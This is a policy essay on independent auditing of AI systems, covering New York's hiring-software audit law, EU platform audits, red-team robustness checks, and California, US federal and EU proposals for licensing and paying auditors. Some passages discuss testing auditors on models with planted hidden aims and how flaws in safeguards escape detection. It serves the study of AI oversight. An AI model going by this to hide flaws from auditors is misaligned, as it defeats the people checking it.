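The city has done little to check compliance. New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the city had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says that the Comptroller's review, published in December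 2025, described enforcement as "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints.

According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI carries out many of these audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

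### What the published bias audits contain

Even the published audits can provide little information about bias. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every one they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so some employers publish unfavourable results.

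A common problem was missing information. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several, far more applicants had missing information than had complete information. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, for a ratio of 0.9, but the software also assessed 20 people whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the selection rate for women would be 45/120 and the ratio would fall to 0.75. In general, if a group has n known applicants of whom s advance, and x applicants are unknown, its selection rate lies between

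s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

Gerchick and colleagues applied this formula to the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. For 70% of the impact ratios, the lowest possible value was below 0.8. That is an extreme case, because it assigns every missing applicant to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

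Some audits didn't use real applicants. The law allows "test data" if an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In one, the auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Neither set could show how the software treats people.

Employers can also rely on an audit of pooled data from other companies that use the same tool. Two employers may set different cut-off scores, so a tool that is fair at one may be unfair at the other. A hospital would have the same problem if it relied on another hospital's test of the sepsis model they both use.

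One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", even when most applicants' sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This could be because the auditor was lenient, because the tools were good, or because employers, who can keep audits private, published only the passes.

### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit at least once a year. Article 37(4) of the Act, quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires the auditor to give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable. Local Law 144 only requires an audit to report numbers.

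The platform still chooses and pays its auditor. The Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits an auditor to ten years in a row with the same platform. Gujarat's limit was three years, and its auditors still made up readings. The large accounting firms that audit platforms have more valuable reputations to protect than a small pollution auditor. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can improve audits in markets with a few large firms, but they think recent US history shows it isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

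*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) explains that the draft rules for these audits asked auditors to consider three risks. Inherent risk is the chance that a breach arises, control risk is the chance that the platform's own controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors commonly multiply the three:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

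If the three risks are 20%, 50% and 10%, the chance that a breach exists and nobody catches it is 1%. An auditor who samples a platform's records can estimate the detection risk from the size of the sample. An auditor testing resistance to attack has no such basis, because attackers may use a method nobody has tried.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compared how auditors handled three of the Act's provisions on algorithms in four first-round reports totaling about 180 pages, including EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok. The study argues for strengthening these audits with algorithmic auditing. Comparing reports can show how the auditors' methods differed, but showing whether their conclusions were right would take independent re-checks like those in Gujarat.

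### What algorithm auditors lack

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people whose work involved or related to algorithm audits, and interviewed ten industry leaders, for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They concluded that the term "audit" was poorly defined and that the field had no widely used standards. This helps explain why these audits vary so much, since two auditors can test the same system in different ways and both call the result an audit.

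Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 audit practitioners and reviewed 435 tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). Many were for setting standards or evaluating systems. Fewer tools helped with other tasks, such as discovering harms nobody had listed in advance or getting a company to act on a finding.

Access is also a problem, because an auditor can be independent of the client and still be unable to examine the product. Wright and colleagues point out that most New York employers rent their hiring software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data or how its system works. The law puts its duties on employers because the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

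These surveys measure what auditors say about their work, not whether their findings are correct. Gujarat's auditors probably would not have admitted in a survey to inventing readings, although Duflo and colleagues report that the auditors, the plants and the regulator all agreed that the old system was unreliable.

### Re-checking an audit of robustness

The Gujarat experiment gives the strongest causal evidence because plants were randomly assigned to the new system, but it covers only one industry in one state. The cases of PIP and the credit-rating agencies show how audits can fail but not how often they do. The New York studies examine real algorithm audits, but those audits measure bias and do not involve attempts to attack the software.

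The lesson about who chooses and pays the auditor probably carries over best to AI, because it doesn't depend on what the auditor measures. A chatbot developer has the same reason to prefer a lenient auditor as a textile plant does. The simplest abuse in Gujarat would also be fairly easy to catch in AI audits, since a second auditor could check the logs to see whether the first had run the attacks it reported.

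Checking whether the first auditor tried hard enough is much harder. A pollution re-check measures nearly the same thing as the audit, so a large and repeated difference suggests a false report. No instrument measures a model's true resistance to attack. If a second red team breaks a safeguard that the first team could not, the first team may have been lazy, less skilled or unlucky.

Suppose a safeguard has a serious flaw that an honest team finds half the time. If two honest teams test it independently, there is a 25% chance that the first misses the flaw and the second finds it. If the first team is corrupt and never reports anything, the chance is 50%. Over 20 flawed safeguards, re-checks would expose about five misses by an honest team and ten by a corrupt one, but over four they would expose about one and two, a difference too small to notice. Gujarat's regulator could compare thousands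 of readings, but there are only a few leading AI developers, so it could take years to collect enough cases to identify a lenient auditor.

One way round this is to test auditors on systems whose flaws are already known. Anthropic did this when it asked four teams to investigate a model in which its researchers had planted a hidden aim. A regulator could mix such models in with an auditor's ordinary work and score the results, much as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings. The scores would be most informative if the auditor couldn't tell which models had planted flaws. Even then, an auditor that finds planted flaws might miss those that arise by accident.

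Paying for accuracy is also harder. A regulator could pay a bonus for each flaw it confirms by repeating the auditor's attack, but that might encourage auditors to collect minor flaws instead of searching for a serious one. An auditor who searched a sound system thoroughly and found no flaws would also earn no bonus. Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem because it rewarded a correct reading whether the plant was clean or dirty.

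## Who would license, pay and oversee auditors across an industry

In Gujarat, a single regulator oversaw every plant and auditor, so it could change who chose and paid the auditors. AI developers answer to several governments, which have adopted different auditing schemes or are still debating them. Most of these schemes are too new for anyone to measure whether they make AI systems safer, but their texts show who would set the standard, who would choose and pay the auditor, what the auditor could see, who would read the report, and what would follow a failure.

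### A market for private regulators

Several American proposals resemble the "regulatory market" that Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described in 2023 and recently updated. Because detailed technical rules for AI can be out of date before they take effect, Hadfield and Clark want governments to decide what results they require and license private regulators, which would compete to find good ways to achieve those results.

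Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a version in which the private bodies are independent verification organisations (IVOs). Scholl, a critic of the idea, summarises it roughly as follows:

1. The government sets safety standards that specify outcomes, not methods.
2. It licenses IVOs to check whether developers meet them.
3. A developer that opts in must get a certificate from one of the licensed IVOs, and gains some protection from lawsuits in return.
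4. An IVO can lose its licence if it fails to make sure that developers meet the standards.

Unlike Fathom's IVOs, Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could also impose meaningful penalties on a developer. An IVO's main sanction would be to refuse a certificate, and it would probably lose the client by doing so.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on AI auditors. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, they are the first US state rules on who may carry out AI audits. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires developers to be audited.

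From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered. Registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or use staff who, in the previous 12 months, were responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The auditor gives the company a report, which must describe the audit's results and limitations. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state's Government Operations Agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

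Legislators weakened one of these protections before passing the law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which collects the bill's versions, an early draft barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept one only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer could therefore write a favorable report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

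SB 813 lets an independent verification organization (IVO) take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The Government Operations Agency must set criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at particular developers. SB 813 gives IVOs no right to see anything a developer doesn't want to show them.

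The definition of a covered audit also changed. In an earlier version of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the audit would assess whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. In the final version, it assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed to comply with state law. An auditor could check that a developer has a procedure for red teaming without attacking the model. IVOs are also supposed to be able to assess a model's risks, but the law doesn't require developers to ask them to.

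The legal benefit of being audited also shrank. At first, the bill would have given developers of certified models a full defence against some lawsuits over harm the models caused. A later draft would have had courts presume that these developers had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. A certificate that blocks lawsuits is worth a lot of money, so developers would look hard for an auditor willing to grant one, but if it barely helps in court, they have little reason to buy an audit at all.

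California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports that it requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that an earlier version would also have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this requirement to address opposition.

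The Hugging Face breach and similar incidents revived the question. On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027 and the opening of the auditors' register forward to 2027. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the order also asked experts to consider placing IVOs inside developers' offices and having them verify the safety documents that SB 53 requires.

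The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and goes much further than the September laws. Under its proposals, the state would set baseline standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). CalMatters reports that the state would license IVOs and could revoke their licences if they lacked independence or expertise. The report also recommends that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report.

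All of this needs new legislation, which California's legislators can propose from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns. In his statement, as CalMatters quotes it, he does not say who should choose the auditors.

### Illinois, Congress and the White House

The Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, which provides for annual independent audits of leading developers from 2028. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the audits as the main difference between this bill and similar laws in California and New York.

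Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. It would require "very large frontier developers" to undergo continuing assessment by licensed IVOs, which would judge whether a developer's safety framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, the Department of Commerce would set the criteria for licensing IVOs, including technical skill and independence from the client. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would oversee the system.

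The bill has stronger penalties than California's laws, up to $1 million per violation per day according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The bill would override state laws that place new duties on developers in areas such as auditing. If Congress passed it in this form, it could block much of what California's experts recommended in November, and perhaps the Illinois audits.

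That is not imminent. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, called for a committee vote. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports compulsory audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the new office would be unprepared and underpowered. That could weaken licensing, because a licence only disciplines an IVO if someone at the office can tell good work from bad. An earlier draft of the bill from the same sponsors would have required audits twice a year but shielded IVOs from liability, removing one deterrent to careless reports.

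President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It describes four layers of checking: controls on the model, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reads the findings of both the team and the auditor. National Law Review points out that the accord does not define independence, set a testing method or require anyone to publish a report. The one-page text does suggest turning these steps into law "over time".

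### Europe's duties and the missing standards

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their use. It lists data poisoning and adversarial inputs among the attacks that developers must guard against where appropriate, but it doesn't set a limit on how often attacks may succeed. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems like hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most developers in the first group will be allowed to assess their own systems.

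Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act identifies partly by the computation used to train them. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. The article doesn't require outsiders to do the testing.

The Code of Practice for these models, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They are exempt if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any. A shortage of auditors would therefore excuse a developer from being audited.

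Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer complies, or if there are signs of a serious risk. The developer doesn't choose these experts, and the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. Neither SB 813 nor the accord gives anyone this power. But the power is for particular investigations, and developers still select the evaluators who do routine testing.

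| Scheme | Status | Who sets the standard | Who chooses the auditor | What can follow a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | enacted, takes effect in 2027–2029 | the state, for auditors only | the developer, if it wants an audit | the auditor loses its designation or registration |
| California's November report | proposed | the state | possibly the state | the auditor loses its licence; the state can shut down a dangerous system |
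| FRONTIER Act | bill in committee | Congress sets the aim, Commerce the criteria for IVOs | the developer, from licensed IVOs | fines, emergency orders, loss of the IVO's licence |
| White House Accord | voluntary | the companies | the developer | the board committee should see that problems are fixed |
| EU rules for the most capable models | Act in force, Code voluntary | the Act, with details in the Code | the developer, or the Commission in an investigation | fines and restrictions on the model |

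The standard is the hardest entry to fill in properly. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows official European standards can presume it meets the corresponding duties. The bodies writing those standards missed their original 2025 deadline and were still developing the ones for technical claims about AI systems in May 2026, according to *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026).

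Brown, whose firm BABL AI carries out audits, argues that AI auditing doesn't need a new profession. Accountants already have an international standard, ISAE 3000, for giving an independent opinion on things other than past financial results. It covers the auditor's independence, the evidence and the form of the report, and it requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "This chatbot is robust" doesn't meet that requirement, but a claim that experts with a stated budget and 40 hours each cannot get answers to a fixed set of forbidden questions might.

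Brown supports this with the EU's audits of large online platforms, which follow rules the Commission modelled on ISAE 3000. Auditors could check whether a platform had a process for managing risk and followed its own policies. They had much more trouble assessing how its algorithms behaved, because almost no criteria existed and each audit firm had to invent its own. Brown's company lobbied for the use of ISAE 3000, so he has a stake in calling it a success, but an interested party might have preferred to leave this difficulty out. The same problem limits ISO 42001, a standard many companies use to show they manage AI responsibly. A certificate shows that a company has suitable policies and procedures, but its model may still fail.

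Other governments are developing the auditing profession before making audits compulsory. In September 2025 the UK published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, with an £11 million innovation fund and plans for a code of ethics and a skills framework. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers voluntary testing tools and has run a pilot pairing companies that use AI with specialist testers. Virginia's legislature ordered a study of whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) are feasible, including whether metrics for the risks exist.

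### Would auditors compete to be lenient?

Freedman argues that IVOs could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Elected officials would decide how much risk the public should accept, and specialists would determine whether a developer exceeds it. Fathom adds that competing verifiers could keep improving their methods, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work didn't hold up in practice. This flexibility has some appeal, because testing methods that worked in 2024 would miss a lot today and statutes are slow to amend.

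Scholl doubts that the facts would stay insulated from politics, and points out that vaccines are politically contested despite being safe. His stronger objection is that developers would choose among the IVOs, so IVOs would do the minimum the government required and otherwise compete on speed and cost. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies before 2008.

Financial auditing shows how weak the penalties can be. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after the fraud at Enron, but governments have since been reluctant to destroy another large accounting firm because so few are left. Regulators could be similarly reluctant to punish an IVO if only three or four were able to audit a leading developer.

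Buyers may not demand strict audits either. Someone buying a building wants a tough fire inspection because they would bear the loss if it burned down, but a company buying access to a chatbot bears little of the harm if a stranger uses the same chatbot to plan an attack. The company might even prefer a developer with a lenient auditor if that meant the chatbot refused fewer requests.

An invented example illustrates how good government supervision would have to be to keep an IVO honest. The IVO can keep a client worth $3 million by overlooking a flaw, but would lose a licence worth $20 million if the government found out. If discovery would be immediate, honesty is the better choice only when the chance of discovery exceeds 15%. If discovery would take ten years and the IVO discounts future losses by 10% a year, the licence is worth only $7.7 million today, and the chance has to exceed 39%.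 SB 813 does not require repeat tests of an IVO's work that would make discovery this likely.

Changing who pays auditors would help only partly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay auditors from a common pool, and Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. But if developers still choose their auditors, lenient auditors will still get more work, whoever pays them. Having the state assign auditors addresses this more directly, so it is the most important recommendation in California's November report, although the report only suggests that the state consider it.

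Scholl sees a drawback in random assignment, because it removes the competition that is supposed to drive better methods. He is right about a pure lottery, but a regulator could give more work to auditors who perform better on models with planted flaws. If one auditor finds eight flaws out of ten and another finds four, the first could get two-thirds of the audits. Auditors would then compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing developers. The scores would be noisy, though. Two auditors who each find half of such flaws on average would still differ by at least four out of ten about 12% of the time, so a regulator would need many test cases before shifting much work between auditors.

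Neither a pool nor assignment would by itself solve the problem of access. OpenAI didn't pay METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach, yet METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want to be let back in. Even an unpaid auditor could lose access after a harsh report, as long as the developer can refuse the next visit. A legal right of entry would remove that threat, and Article 92 is the nearest existing example. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to admit several evaluation groups, with the same access as their own safety staff. This would help because a developer could not easily shut out every group.

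Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements prevent audits done for show. New York's law on hiring software gives some support to both views, since few employers published audits and some of those audits revealed little. But the law is weakly enforced, so it is a poor test of what a strict law would do.

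Insurers could provide a different kind of check, because they lose money if an auditor misses a serious flaw. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. He predicts in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* that insurers will demand audits before covering AI developers or businesses that depend on their models. One of AVERI's funders, the AI Underwriting Company, already combines insurance for AI agents with certification against its own standard.

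This should work best for ordinary losses, such as a customer-service agent that leaks data, and less well for the risks the FRONTIER Act addresses. California law treats $1 billion of damage from a single event as catastrophic. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million would bear a tenth of that, so it would have much less reason than society to pay for a thorough search.

### Are there enough auditors?

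If a government required strict audits and chose the auditors well, the six companies that signed the White House Accord would be a reasonable minimum to cover. METR has six people at Anthropic, so teams of that size at all six companies would require 36 auditors. If each company also released a major model every three months, and five people spent four weeks testing each one, the testing would take another 2,400 working days a year, or about 11 full-time staff.

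AVERI's budget gives a rough idea of what these 47 auditors would cost. At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million for a staff of 14. If the $13 million has to last two years, that is about $460,000 per person per year, or about $22 million a year for 47 auditors.

Computing power could add a lot to the cost of audits. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). At AVERI's rate, the investigators' days at OpenAI would have cost less than a tenth of that. If each of the 24 model releases needed as much computing power as that investigation, the yearly total would rise to about $31 million.

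METR alone has reported funding commitments of about $71 million, which would pay for this programme for a little over two years. If the six companies split the cost, each would pay about $5 million a year, or roughly 1% of SB 53's revenue threshold for a large developer. Money is therefore not the main obstacle to limited audits of the leading companies.

Skilled people are harder to find. In their guidelines for policymakers, O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues call for experts in fields such as cybersecurity, mental health and physical safety, as well as people who can examine a company's internal incentives. Critics consider six people too few to audit Anthropic. Sixty at each of six companies would mean 360 specialists before anyone tested a release, and the developers want to hire the same people.

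Someone also has to supervise the auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives an estimate by California's Government Operations Agency that an earlier version of the register would cost the agency $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors covered that through registration fees, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small group of red-teamers. The state has little expertise of its own so far. Friedrich (2026) reports in *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* that two scientists became the state's first advisers on frontier AI safety in July.

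### Making audits go further

The estimate above leaves out every hospital model, hiring tool and small chatbot. If 2,000 such systems each needed a 100-day audit every year, the work would take about 900 auditors. If only the 200 riskiest got the full audit and the other 1,800 got a five-day check, it would take about 130. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels similarly call for more demanding audits of leading developers than of others.

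The saving depends on putting each system in the right tier, and developers will want the lower one. The FRONTIER Act counts a model as frontier only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computation, the law would not cover it. According to the LessWrong post, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the Department of Commerce could not extend the law to that model.

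Accreditation can save work when several governments want the same thing checked. Suppose California, Illinois, Congress and the EU each required a separate 500-day audit of a developer, for a total of 2,000 working days. If all four trusted the same accredited auditor, one full audit and three 50-day supplements for local rules would take 650 days. SB 813 moves toward this by directing the state to accept, where practicable, audits done for similar requirements elsewhere.

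Sharing the parts of an audit that check records makes sense, since four auditors reading the same logs will mostly find the same things. But in attack testing, a second red team often finds flaws that the first one missed, so governments that accept each other's audits could spend some of the money they save on a second, independent team.

Auditors could also share computers and secure places to run dangerous tests. California plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for research and safety testing, and the November report suggests funding it with a surcharge on developers' audit fees. A 10% surcharge on $31 million in fees would raise $3.1 million, enough for seven or eight investigations as large as METR's but not for a major computing cluster. One shared test site would cost less to secure than a separate site for each auditor, but thieves would have more to gain from breaking into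 it.

A shared facility would also make auditors more independent. With public computing power, METR would not have had to depend on OpenAI's credits and model to read the Hugging Face transcripts. It could also have run the transcripts through another developer's open-weight model and compared the results.
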